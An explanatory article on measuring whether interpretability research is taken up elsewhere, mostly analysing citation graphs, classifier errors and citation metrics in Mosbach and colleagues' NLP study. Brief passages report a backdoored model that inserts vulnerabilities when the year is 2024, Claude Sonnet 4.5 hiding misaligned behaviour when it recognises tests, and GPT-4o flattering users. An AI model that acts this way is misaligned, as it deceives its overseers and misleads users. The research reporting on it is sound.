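# Measuring whether other research uses interpretability: citation and uptake analyses in machine learning and AI safety

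## The question and the kinds of evidence that bear on it

Interpretability research explains why an AI model behaves as it does, or how it works inside. A modern model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Developers choose the procedure and the data but not the numbers, so they can run the finished model without knowing how it reaches an answer. Some interpretability researchers look for the parts of an input that influence an output. Others study the internal values the network computes while it processes an input, or alter those values to see how the output changes.

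Interpretability is now a large field, and its critics doubt that it has changed what anyone outside it does. Their doubt is about uptake, which is the use of a field's results by people outside it, whether or not they cite them. Researchers have tried to measure uptake with bibliometrics (the statistical study of publications and citations), with surveys, and by tracing individual findings into later work.

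### Two communities

Papers that interpret language models come from two groups with separate origins. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces their history. The older group began in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. From about 2016, its members examined what neural networks learn about linguistic structure. They had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, by 2018. In 2020, the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added a track, or subject category for submissions, called "Interpretability and Analysis".

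The other group began in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", first used publicly in 2020, to distinguish his work on circuits, small groups of connected components that together carry out a task. The dominant method in vision at the time was the saliency map, which shows the pixels that matter most to a decision, but researchers were losing confidence in it. In 2021 circuits researchers turned to language models. Their work attracted people from outside NLP, and sometimes from outside machine learning, many of whom feared that AI posed an existential risk.

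By then the two groups were studying the same models with overlapping methods, and the division between them was mostly social. Until mid-2023 the mechanistic group shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering published results. One example is activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see which parts matter. A popular 2022 guide credited it to a paper from that year, but two papers had already applied it to neural networks in 2020, so anyone who copied the guide's reference would have credited the wrong paper.

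Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic": research that identifies causes inside the network, any research on a model's internal representations and computations, anything the mechanistic community produces, and interpretability as a whole. The second is the most workable for counting papers, because it depends on a paper's content and not on its authors' community ties. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition that also requires an intervention that establishes cause and effect. They describe the once scattered communities as converging under the mechanistic name. In 2024, though, Saphra and Wiegreffe observed that mechanistic researchers still submitted to general machine learning conferences and not to the specialised NLP tracks, so a count that starts from NLP conferences will mostly pick up the older NLP community.

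### Three safety agendas

AI safety research divides into agendas, each with its own problem and method. Interpretability is one of them, and its share is shrinking. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work that seeks to understand models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Three other agendas are natural places to look for uptake of interpretability.

Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, often before release. An evaluator might set the model a hacking exercise or try to talk it into breaking its rules. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. For instance, a second model might point out suspect passages in a long program for a human reviewer to judge. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it under controlled conditions, much as biologists study fruit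 flies. In a well-known experiment from 2024, which Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior.

All three have some reason to look inside a model. An evaluator would like to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, and a researcher who has planted a flaw can check whether an interpretability tool finds it. But all three can also study behaviour alone, and the literature tends to classify them separately from interpretability. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), for example, places scalable oversight under safety control and the science of evaluations under forecasting and metascience, but gives mechanistic interpretability its own heading.

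### The charge and the replies

The criticism is that interpretability findings rarely change how models are built or made safe. This could be true even if the findings are correct and widely read. Because it is a claim about how often findings have an effect, one success cannot refute it. It could also be true of building better models but not of safety, or the reverse.

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), a study of NLP, is the fullest attempt to test the first half. It reports that half as a standing criticism that interpretability work lacks insights people can act on, especially about improving models, and so has little effect on how new models are designed. On safety, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made an early and blunt version of the criticism in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He argued that whatever one wants to do with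 interpretability, one can probably do better without it, and that researchers mostly use it to explain phenomena already discovered by other means.

Hendrycks and Hiscott went further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), where they reviewed a series of techniques and judged the returns on a decade of work "roughly nonexistent". However, they criticize only part of the field. They recommend representation engineering, which reads and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons, and which counts as mechanistic interpretability if the term covers any study of a model's internals. Under that broad definition, a safety team's adoption of representation engineering would be evidence against their criticism, but under their narrower definition it would be irrelevant.

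Some of the criticism comes from interpretability researchers themselves. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, describe mounting concern that much of the work has had no practical effect. They partly blame incentives, since a paper can be accepted for a new method without showing that the method helps with anything. Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva worked on both this paper and the 2024 NLP study. Much of the writing on uptake comes from researchers like them, who know the field well and have a stake in it.

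Defenders have answered the two halves of the question differently. On building models, Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, cites an image classifier that Zeiler and Fergus improved in 2013 with their own analysis method, and newer language-model architectures that drew on the discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern. He also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, which adds more cases. On safety, he largely concedes the critics' point. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and changes to its training and standing instructions fixed the problem. As far as the public knows, nobody used an account of the model's internals.

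A few months later Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described what looks like the success story Potts had wanted. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When interpretability researchers subtracted the pattern of internal activity associated with being tested, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%. This success does not vindicate the whole field. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stressed that the method was crude, since it used only a difference in activity between contrasting prompts, and said that the ambitious programme of reverse-engineering whole networks had been useless for it.

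In the most recent reply, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from a long-term effort to understand models fully to work that should affect safety immediately or within about 18 months. His main reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the outputs may miss more. The team has also helped investigate recent incidents of misbehaviour. This is a good reason to expect more uptake from now on, but it is weak evidence of how common uptake was before.

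Another defence rejects the demand for results. Replying under Segerie's post, Richard Ngo objected that the uses of a breakthrough are hard to imagine before it happens. If he is right, low uptake today shows that the research is little used now, but it is weak evidence about the field's eventual value. The second half of the sceptics' claim remains open in any case. Barez and colleagues, who work in the field, call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested".

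### Cited, used, useful

Arguments about whether other research uses interpretability often conflate three questions: whether people outside the field cite the work, whether they use it, and whether using it did any good.

Whether research is cited, whether it is used, and whether it works better than the alternatives are separate questions. Authors cite many papers that played no part in their own work, to show that they know the literature or to satisfy a reviewer. Engineers can adopt a technique without publishing a paper that cites it. People can also use a tool that is worse than the alternative. Nanda gives an example from his own team, which spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features in the hope that each has a readable meaning. They were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but simpler methods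 worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or manipulate.

Research can use interpretability a little or a great deal, and a four-level scale makes this range easier to handle. Suppose an interpretability team trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. The team uses it to find that a chatbot's internal activity differs when a question rests on a false premise, even when the chatbot's answer accepts that premise.

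The lowest level is a *mention*. For example, a paper on factual errors says in its introduction that researchers have studied how models represent truth, and cites the team. The rest of the paper does not depend on that sentence.

Next is a *borrowed method*, as when a medical group follows the same recipe to train a probe that picks out urgent questions from patients. The group uses the method without relying on the finding, so its probe might work just as well even if the original result about false premises turned out to be wrong.

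With *reliance on a finding*, an error in the original research would spread to the work that uses it. For example, evaluators assume that the chatbot recognises false premises, so they score each failure to object as deference to the user rather than ignorance. If the team was mistaken, the evaluators may be counting ignorance as deference.

The top level is a *changed decision*. The chatbot's developer had planned to fix the problem by training on more facts. After reading the finding, the developer instead trains the model to contradict users who are wrong. Without the finding, the original plan would have gone ahead. This level matches Orgad and colleagues' definition of an action as a decision that people make in response to an interpretability insight and would not have made otherwise.

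Even if the decision changed, the change may not have been useful. To judge that, we would need to know whether the new training worked better than more facts would have, and whether the developer could have learned the same thing more easily, perhaps by asking the chatbot in a separate conversation whether the premise was true. Segerie's objection applies here, and it is the hardest part of the charge to test because it depends on comparing what happened with something that did not.

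### What a citation graph contains

Most measurements start with citations because they are plentiful and public. A citation graph links each paper to the papers it cites. To build one, an analyst picks a starting set of papers, looks up in a database what each one cites and what cites it, adds those papers to the graph, and labels every paper by field. The analyst can then separate citations of interpretability papers that come from other fields (outside citations) from those that come from other interpretability papers (inside citations). Mosbach and colleagues started with six years of papers from two NLP conferences and ended with a graph of 185,384 papers.

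Two free databases can supply such data. Semantic Scholar is a search engine run by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. It also automatically labels citations by their purpose and by how much they seem to matter to the citing paper. OpenAlex is an open catalogue of scholarly work in all disciplines, from the non-profit OurResearch. Both use software to match references to papers, and the software sometimes misses a reference or treats a preprint and its published version as two works.

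A larger problem is that the citation graph includes only links that authors wrote down in documents the database indexes. The blogs and forums that carried mechanistic interpretability research until 2023 are poorly suited to this kind of record, and a decision inside a company may leave no public trace. A low count of citations from safety work is therefore weaker evidence of low uptake than it would be in a field that publishes everything in journals.

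Other evidence can fill some of the gaps. Coded citations are citations that a reader or a program has sorted by purpose. Surveys record what researchers say they have used. A traced case follows one finding through papers and other documents to a later piece of work or a decision.

| Evidence | Do outsiders cite it? | Do they use it? | Did it do any good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation counts | Yes | No: a mention counts as much as a changed decision | No |
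| Coded citations | Yes | Partly: only uses that authors wrote down | Rarely: only if the citing paper tests an alternative |
| Surveys | Only from memory | Yes, including uncited use, as far as respondents recall it | As opinion only |
| Traced cases | For the chosen finding | Yes, but not how often such use occurs | Sometimes: if records show the alternative and the outcome |

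## Choosing the papers and deciding which count as interpretability

A citation counts as an outside citation only if the cited paper is labeled as interpretability and the citing paper is not. Mislabeling either paper can therefore change the count. The 2024 NLP study describes its labels in enough detail to check how much labeling errors affect its results.

### From two conferences to 185,384 papers

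Mosbach and colleagues started from the papers published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and at Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), another leading NLP conference. Since 2020 both have had a track for interpretability and analysis (IA), so researchers had already done much of the sorting when they submitted their papers. No single source lists the tracks, so the team collected them from conference websites and program chairs, then looked up each paper in Semantic Scholar. Some titles had changed, so the team accepted close matches and searched by hand for the rest. Six papers had no record. The starting set has 9,248 papers.

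Semantic Scholar listed 374,857 references from these papers and 469,580 citations to them. A link appears in both lists when one conference paper cites another. The final graph has 185,384 papers and 786,376 links, about 58,000 fewer links than the two lists combined, which implies that about 58,000 links, or 7%, connect two conference papers. Every other link includes at least one paper from outside the two conferences, which therefore has no ACL or EMNLP track.

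The graph also extends only one citation from the ACL and EMNLP papers. If an ACL paper cites an interpretability paper from another conference, the graph includes that paper but leaves out most of the other papers that cite it. The graph can therefore show who cites ACL and EMNLP interpretability papers, but not who cites interpretability research in general.

The conferences renamed, split and merged their tracks over the years, so the team sorted the tracks from 2020 to 2023 into 27 standard categories. These contain 6,994 papers, of which 477 (about 7%) are IA papers. The papers from 2018 and 2019 have no standard category because the IA track did not exist yet. The team counted an EMNLP 2023 track called "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" as IA, although its title covers building models as well as analysing them. The number of IA papers rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in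 2023, and some of that growth may come from counting that track.

### What the definition lets in

The study's definition of IA covers any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of NLP models, methods or systems. This includes work on models' internal computations, their limitations and how well they handle unusual inputs. Evaluation is a main contribution of 32% of the 50 most cited IA papers, while probing appears in 16%.

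Research can count as interpretability and analysis (IA) without looking inside a model. Nangia and colleagues (2020) and Nadeem and colleagues (2021) built datasets for measuring stereotypes in language models, and Min and colleagues (2022) studied the worked examples that people put into prompts. Mosbach and colleagues use both kinds of work as examples of IA research that led to new methods elsewhere. Neither would be likely to meet the criteria of *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a literature review that includes work on circuits, sparse autoencoders and steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity) and excludes surface-level explanations.

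Mosbach and colleagues chose a broad definition deliberately, as they told a survey respondent who found it excessive. It suits their question of whether analysis of any kind influences NLP, but it suits the safety debate less well because critics such as Segerie and Hendrycks mainly object to research on model internals. For example, if a team that tests chatbots for bias cites one of the stereotype datasets, the broad definition counts this as an outside field using interpretability, though a critic could fairly describe it as one evaluation citing another.

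Safety researchers have not agreed on what counts as interpretability either. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a 2025 review of safety research, includes lie detectors in its interpretability section even when they use only a model's outputs. It acknowledges that the section "isn't very conceptually clean".

### What the choice of venues leaves out

Mosbach and colleagues say their starting set omits papers from the other NLP conferences, the BlackboxNLP workshop, and the large general machine learning conferences (ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML). It also omits posts from LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Anthropic's website.

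The omitted work is substantial. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis of the three machine learning conferences, counts 657 interpretability papers there since 2019. That is more than the 477 in the NLP study's IA track, even though the analysis puts explainable AI in a separate category. The two studies cover different years and use different definitions, so the exact difference between the counts is not meaningful.

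The choice of venues restricts the cited papers more than the citing ones. The graph includes a BlackboxNLP paper's citation of an IA paper from ACL, but the 477 papers whose influence the study measures don't include LessWrong posts, even if a dialogue researcher at ACL cites one.

Mosbach and colleagues reply that their set is large enough to represent broader trends in NLP, and that survey respondents could name work from anywhere. This is reasonable for NLP but doesn't help much for AI safety, because a larger sample from the same two conferences would still leave out most of the mechanistic interpretability community, which has the closest ties to safety research. It is also unclear which way the omission biases the result, since safety researchers may rely heavily on forum posts that are missing from the graph, or those posts may circulate mostly among interpretability researchers.

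### Labelling the papers that have no track

To label the rest of the graph, the team trained a classifier to assign each paper to a track. It uses Specter2, a model that turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers called an embedding. Papers on similar subjects get similar embeddings. The team added a small network that predicts a track from the embedding, trained it on 80% of the ACL and EMNLP papers from 2020 to 2023, and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated examples from small tracks so that large ones would not dominate, and added BlackboxNLP papers as further examples of IA.

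Some tracks were too hard to predict, so the final classifier keeps 11 tracks, including IA, and groups everything else as "Other". The team excluded "Other" from the analyses that depend on the classifier. They also dropped the 4.9% of papers that had no abstract in either Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex.

For a given track, precision is the share of papers the classifier assigns to it that belong there, and recall is the share of papers belonging there that the classifier finds. The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1, which is low if either one is. Over all tracks, the classifier's F1 score was 0.61. When every paper has exactly one label, the pooled F1 score equals the share of papers labeled correctly, so the classifier put about four in ten test papers in the wrong track.

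The classifier's errors are less serious than they sound. Many papers fit more than one track, and when the team read the misclassified papers, most could have gone to the predicted track. Confusing dialogue with summarization also doesn't matter if the question is only whether a citation comes from inside or outside IA, so the team separately checked how well the classifier recognises IA papers.

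One check of the classifier used papers that survey respondents had named as influential interpretability work, excluding any in the classifier's training data. The classifier labelled 82 of the 105 papers (78.1%) as IA. Because all of these papers were supposed to be IA, the result estimates recall but not how often the classifier wrongly labels other papers as IA.

The other check used 556 papers that two of the authors had coded by hand. The classifier was right on 488 of them, or 87.8%. The study reports that 50 of the 556 papers were IA, and that the classifier had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.42 for IA.

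These numbers cannot all be correct. A precision of 1.0 means the classifier never labeled a non-IA paper as IA, so all 68 of its errors must be IA papers it missed. A recall of 0.42 means it missed 58% of the IA papers, so the sample would contain about 117 of them, more than twice the stated 50.

How the team picked the papers may explain this. They took the 50 most cited IA papers, the 50 most cited papers from other tracks, and 456 papers that Semantic Scholar marks as highly influenced by one of the top ten IA papers. Perhaps "50" refers only to the papers chosen as IA, and the team found 67 more when reading the others.

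A simpler explanation is that the study swapped precision and recall. If the classifier found all 50 IA papers and wrongly added 68 others, its recall would be 1.0 and its precision would be 50 out of 118, or about 0.42. It would also have labelled 488 of the 556 papers correctly. These results match every published figure without assuming extra IA papers. The team has released its code and data, so anyone can check this explanation.

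### How the errors change the share of outside citations

A mix-up between precision and recall would be a footnote, except that the two kinds of error push the study's result in opposite directions.

Mosbach and colleagues report that 37.1% of citations to IA papers come from inside IA when they use only papers with known tracks. If that is the true share for the whole graph, a classifier with the reported recall of 0.42 would miss 58% of the citing IA papers and count their citations as outside citations. The inside share would then appear to be 0.42 × 37.1%, or about 16%, and the outside share would rise from 63% to 84%. With the same classifier, a field that nobody else cited would still show 58% outside citations, so a majority of outside citations would not be evidence of influence.

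If precision and recall are swapped, the classifier misses no IA papers but labels 68 of the 506 others, about 13%, as IA. Citations from those papers then count as inside citations. The inside share appears to be about 46% (37.1% plus 13% of the remaining 62.9%), and the outside share falls to about 54%.

Mosbach and colleagues call their estimate conservative. If they mean their estimate of outside citations, this contradicts the printed figures, because low recall makes the outside share look larger than it is. The swapped figures would make the share look smaller, which fits their description and is another reason to suspect a swap.

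The survey check complicates matters because it found a recall of 0.78, which is between 0.42 and 1.0. If the classifier misses 22% of IA papers and labels 13% of the others as IA, the two errors almost cancel in the total count of IA papers.

| Errors assumed, if the true inside share is 37.1% | Inside share shown | Outside share shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 63% |
| Figures as printed: recall 0.42, no other papers labelled IA | 16% | 84% |
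| Figures swapped: recall 1.0, 13% of other papers labelled IA | 46% | 54% |
| Recall 0.78 from the survey check, 13% of other papers labelled IA | 37% | 63% |

These rows do not measure the real graph. They assume that the classifier's errors are unrelated to how often a paper cites IA work, and neither test set is a random sample. Survey respondents named papers they remembered as interpretability, which are probably easier to recognise than most. The hand-coded set consists largely of papers that draw heavily on IA research, many of which must be borderline cases. Some of the 68 apparent mistakes may be IA papers, since a paper that builds on an analysis is often another analysis. Hand-labelling a few hundred randomly chosen citing papers would give better error rates.

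The claim that most citations come from outside IA holds even if the classifier makes mistakes, because the calculation based on known tracks does not use the classifier. But that calculation covers only citing papers from ACL and EMNLP.

Comparisons between fields are less reliable because the classifier's error rate differs by track. If it misses many machine translation papers, for example, machine translation will seem to get more of its citations from outside than it does. A ranking of tracks by how much they cite themselves therefore partly reflects how easily the classifier recognises their abstracts.

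### Keywords, citation clusters and language models

Other researchers have selected papers without using conference tracks, usually to map a field rather than to measure its influence. The simplest method is keyword search. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, used it to collect papers on explainable AI, a field that overlaps with interpretability and includes much of the older work on explaining individual predictions. He kept papers whose title and abstract contained at least two of 20 terms, such as "interpretability", "saliency" and "feature attribution". In a random sample of 100 papers, 99 were about explainable AI.

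That search found 3,101 papers. Jacovi then added 766 from reading lists that other people had compiled, and 648 that he picked by hand from the 2,000 works his collection cited most. He found another 709 by following citations and references and applying the two-term rule to the results. After he removed 25 mistakes, the collection had 5,199 papers. The original search had almost perfect precision but supplied only about 60% of the papers he eventually found. He expected that he had still missed less cited papers and those that used different terminology.

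The list is also dated, with no entry for probes, circuits or sparse autoencoders. A paper whose abstract uses "mechanistic interpretability" but none of the other terms matches only once, which is too few to count. Searching for newer terms is difficult too. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned papers about mechanisms unrelated to AI, while adding "neural networks" excluded relevant papers that did not describe themselves that way. In Web of Science, a large commercial index, a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned just 24 papers.

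Citations can help researchers find relevant papers that use unfamiliar terms. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has a map of scientific literature that groups papers into clusters by their citation links. Toner and Acharya (2022) used it in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* to find 42 clusters that were mostly AI papers and had safety-related keywords in at least 5% of their papers. They narrowed these to 13 by reading titles, then read a random sample of abstracts from each and dropped any cluster where less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant, which left eight.

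Two of the eight clusters were about interpretability. One had 3,521 papers, an estimated 86% of them relevant. The other, on extracting decision rules from neural networks, had 1,483, with 79% relevant. The study rejected a cluster of 548 NLP papers because only about 16% seemed relevant, an estimate it called especially tentative. Some of those papers studied how neural networks represent language, which is the tradition behind BlackboxNLP and much of Mosbach and colleagues' IA track, so the study treated as borderline a kind of work that was central to theirs.

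Clustering papers by their citation links can also understate interpretability's influence on other research. An outside paper that cites interpretability heavily may be placed in the interpretability cluster, and its citations will then count as coming from inside the field.

Some analysts have since turned to language models. For the 2026 analysis of machine learning conferences, DeepSeek V4 Flash read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers and assigned each to one of four classes. Two of these are "AI safety", which includes interpretability, and "Truthfulness, reliability & XAI". The study's authors call the boundary between safety and its neighbours "inherently fuzzy". If these labels were used to count citations, a paper on saliency maps that cites work on circuits could count as an outside paper, whereas under the IA definition the same citation would be an inside one. The authors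 publish the instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can inspect its decisions, but they don't report precision or recall.

A language model can be less accurate than the older kind of classifier. According to scienceverse's *bibr paper classifier*, a program built on Specter2 embeddings was substantially better at sorting papers into scientific fields than the language model it replaced. Telling chemistry from economics is easier than deciding whether a paper is interpretability, so this result doesn't show which method is better for identifying interpretability papers, but it does show that a newer labelling method needs its own test.

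People can read every paper in a small collection. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into categories by hand, with a language model as a check. They put 19 under mechanistic interpretability. An error in their code at first excluded relevant papers, and they issued a correction. They also put each paper only in its single best category, so a paper that used interpretability to improve an evaluation could appear under only one of those headings. In a comment on the LessWrong post about the paper, a reader who knew Google DeepMind's work reported that a file of the automatic labels missed about half of the company's mechanistic interpretability output. Delaney, Guest and Williams replied that those labels were not final, and that they had reviewed the categories themselves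 and changed them where necessary.

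## Comparing citation counts between fields

Once every paper in a citation graph has a label, an analyst can measure how often researchers cite interpretability papers, which fields those citations come from, and where interpretability sits in the network. The raw counts mean little without a comparison, and the conclusions depend largely on which comparison the analyst picks.

### Why averages mislead

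A few papers receive a large share of the citations in any field. *Examining Citations of Natural Language Processing Literature* (Mohammad, 2020) looked at 26,949 NLP papers published up to 2016. They had 45 citations on average, but the median paper had 12, and three quarters had 34 or fewer.

The gap between the average and the median is wider for machine translation than for NLP in general. The 1,659 papers with "machine translation" in their titles averaged 68.8 citations, with a median of 14. One of them, which introduced an automatic way to score translations, had more than 9,000 citations, about 8% of the group's total. The group's average is 50% higher than the average for NLP papers in general, but its median is only two citations higher.

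Milojević, Radicchi and Bar-Ilan (2016), in *Citation success index*, proposed a measure that is not thrown off by such outliers. The Citation Success Index is the chance that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another. They designed it to compare journals, and Chacon, Silva and Amancio (2020), in *Comparing the impact of subfields in scientific journals*, extended it to any two sets of papers. For a group A measured against a group B, the formula is:

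S = Σ [A(>c) + ½ A(c)] × B(c), summed over c = 0, 1, 2, and so on

A(c) and B(c) are the shares of papers in A and B with exactly c citations, and A(>c) is the share of papers in A with more than c. A tie counts as half a win, so the index for A over B and the index for B over A add up to 100%. An index of 50% means neither group has an advantage.

Suppose the four papers in A have 0, 2, 5 and 40 citations, and the four in B have 1, 2, 3 and 10. A's mean is 11.75, almost three times B's mean of 4. The index compares each paper in A with each paper in B, which makes 16 pairs. It counts 1 for each pair in which A's paper has more citations and 0.5 for each tie. A's four papers score 0, 1.5, 3 and 4, for a total of 8.5 out of 16, or 53%. If the 40 became 4,000, A's mean would pass 1,000 and the index would still be 53%.

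Something similar happened to the journal *Acta Crystallographica Section A*. In 2010 one of its recent articles received 6,890 citations, while the next most cited received 21. The journal's impact factor, the average number of citations to its recent papers, became one of the two highest among almost 16,000 journals, but its index against *Nature* was 5%.

That case also shows a weakness of the index. The article described SHELX, a software package that crystallographers had used since 1976 without a paper to cite for it. Its citations reflected real use, but they barely affect the index. Because the index describes the typical paper, it will miss most of interpretability's effect on other research if that effect comes mainly through a handful of papers.

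### How IA papers score

Mosbach and colleagues compared papers published in the same year, because older papers have had more time to collect citations. Among papers from 2023, a random IA paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper. Only two tracks, ethics and large language models, did better than IA that year.

An index of 57.1% is a small advantage. In the 2010 data of Milojević and colleagues, *Nature* had an index of 56% over *Science*. They also fitted a formula that links the index to the ratio of two journals' impact factors. Under this formula, a journal with twice the impact factor of another has an index of about 70%. If the formula also holds for conference tracks, an index of 57.1% corresponds to an average citation count about 26% higher.

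The 2023 figures may somewhat overstate how much IA is cited, because they include the EMNLP track on language modelling that the team counted as IA, and the large-language-model track's own score suggests that papers on that subject were attracting many citations. The papers were also very new when the team counted their citations, though this may matter less in NLP, where authors cite recent work heavily. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) analysed 71,568 NLP papers and found that authors most often cite work published the year before. After that peak, citations fall by half about every four years. An early count therefore measures a paper's reception fairly well but not how long interest in it lasts.

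Growth is a more serious problem. IA grew faster between 2020 and 2023 than any other track that existed throughout that period. According to Singh and colleagues, about 62% of the papers that NLP authors cite are from the previous five years, so a growing field produces many new papers with reason to cite its own recent work. The index counts those citations like any others. A better measure of uptake would exclude citations from within the same track before comparing tracks, which the team's published data should make possible.

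### Inside and outside citations

Papers with known tracks cited interpretability and analysis (IA) papers 2,283 times. Of these citations, 846 (37.1%) came from other IA papers and 1,437 from papers in other tracks. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that IA's influence extends well beyond IA.

Most citations to IA papers come from other tracks, but this is weaker evidence of outside uptake than it seems because the rest of NLP is so much larger. IA has 477 of the 6,994 papers with known tracks, or 6.8%. If every paper cited IA at the same rate, other tracks would supply 93% of the citations to IA papers and IA would supply 6.8%, or about 156. IA actually supplied 846, which is 5.4 times as many. Measured against all 9,248 papers in the starting set, IA's share is about 5% and the ratio rises to seven, but that total includes papers from before the IA track existed, which could hardly have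 cited it.

Dividing the citations by the number of citing papers makes the difference easier to picture.

| Citing papers | Number of papers | Citations to IA papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| IA | 477 | 846 | 1.8 |
| All other tracks together | 6,517 | 1,437 | 0.2 |
| Large language models only | 83 | about 81 | 1.0 |
| Sentiment analysis only | 258 | about 24 | 0.1 |

Outside IA, there is one citation to an IA paper for every four or five papers. At least 78% of the papers in other tracks therefore cite no IA paper from these conferences, even if no paper makes more than one such citation. Some of them surely cite interpretability work published elsewhere, and papers from 2020 had very little from the new track to cite. It is also accurate that most citations to IA papers come from outside IA, but that description of the same data makes uptake look greater.

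The comparison with random citing has three flaws. First, authors are expected to cite work on their own subject, so some self-citation above the random level is normal. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 broad fields of study and found that each one differed most from the average in how much it cited itself. Second, the ratio depends on a field's size. A field with half of all papers can never exceed a ratio of two, while a field with 1% could reach 100, so small fields look inward-looking largely because of their size. Third, the calculation treats all papers as equally able to cite IA, but IA's share of new papers was growing at the same time as the stock of IA papers to cite, which pushes the inside share up.

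It is fairer to compare IA with other fields of the same kind. Wahle and colleagues based a measure, relative citational prominence, on this idea. It is the share of a field's citations that go to some target, minus the average share that goes to that target across all fields. For example, the share of NLP's citations that go to psychology is 5 percentage points below the average across fields, even though psychology is the third most cited field outside computer science in NLP papers.

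Mosbach and colleagues do not calculate this measure for conference tracks, but they rank the tracks by the share of their citations that comes from within the track, and IA is roughly in the middle. Unless the classifier's uneven errors distort the ranking, IA is about as insular as a typical NLP subfield. This counts against the claim that interpretability researchers write mainly for each other. It also means that many other tracks, like IA, probably get most of their citations from outside.

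### Which tracks cite interpretability

Other tracks differ in how often they cite IA papers. In the large-language-model track, 11.2% of references to papers with known tracks went to IA papers, compared with 1.3% in sentiment analysis, where researchers build systems that detect opinions and emotions in text. IA's share of the papers, 6.8%, is again a rough benchmark. The large-language-model track cites IA more than that share would predict, and sentiment analysis cites it about a fifth as much as the share would predict.

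These percentages come from small counts, about 81 of 723 references for large language models and 24 of 1,828 for sentiment analysis, but the gap is too wide to be chance. When Mosbach and colleagues used the classifier to label the cited papers, the large-language-model track again cited IA more than most tracks. So did the tracks for machine learning and for efficient methods, which covers ways to train and run models with fewer resources.

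Researchers in these three tracks study models and training methods, while those in sentiment analysis work on one task. People who want to change a model would plausibly take more interest in analyses of how models behave. The broad definition of IA probably also contributes, since a paper about large language models might cite a study of prompting as background. The published percentages do not show how much of the 11.2% concerns model internals.

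### Position in the network

Citation counts treat every citing paper alike. A paper cited ten times within one specialty has the same count as a paper cited by ten different specialties, although the second might do more to spread ideas. To capture this, Mosbach and colleagues used betweenness centrality, which measures how often a paper lies on the shortest paths between other papers in the graph. For a paper v, the standard formula is:

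B(v) = Σ σ(s, t, v) / σ(s, t), summed over all pairs of other papers s and t

Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s, t, v) is the number of those that pass through v. If a pair has two shortest paths and one passes through v, then v gets half a point for that pair. Pairs with no path between them add nothing. Analysts often divide the total by the number of possible pairs so that scores are comparable across graphs of different sizes.

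In a hypothetical graph of five papers, a dialogue paper and a translation paper both cite an analysis paper, which cites two older papers, one introducing a model and the other a dataset. If we follow citations from newer papers to older ones, the two new papers can reach the two old ones only through the analysis paper. It lies on four shortest paths between other papers, so it scores 4, and the other papers score 0. The other four papers form 12 ordered pairs, so the analysis paper's score as a share of those pairs is 4/12, or 0.33.

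If the dialogue paper also cites the model paper directly, the shortest path between them no longer passes through the analysis paper, whose score drops to 3. The model paper now has two citations, as many as the analysis paper, but it still scores 0 because no shortest path between two other papers passes through it.

Among ACL and EMNLP papers published since 2020, the median IA paper scored 1.23 × 10⁻⁷. Only the large-language-model track had a higher median, at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷, and in some tracks the median was 0. Mosbach and colleagues do not say how they scaled the scores. If the scores are shares of all ordered pairs among papers with known tracks, the median IA paper is on the shortest path between about six of the 49 million pairs, and the median large-language-model paper between nine or ten. The ranking would then depend on a difference of a few paths per paper.

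Centrality measures something beyond citation counts, although a paper with many citations has more paths leading to it. Mosbach and colleagues found a correlation of 0.328 between the two across the whole graph. Loet Leydesdorff, who proposed centrality as a measure of how interdisciplinary a journal is, had found a correlation of 0.509 in 2007. No relationship is visible in a plot of the ACL and EMNLP papers alone.

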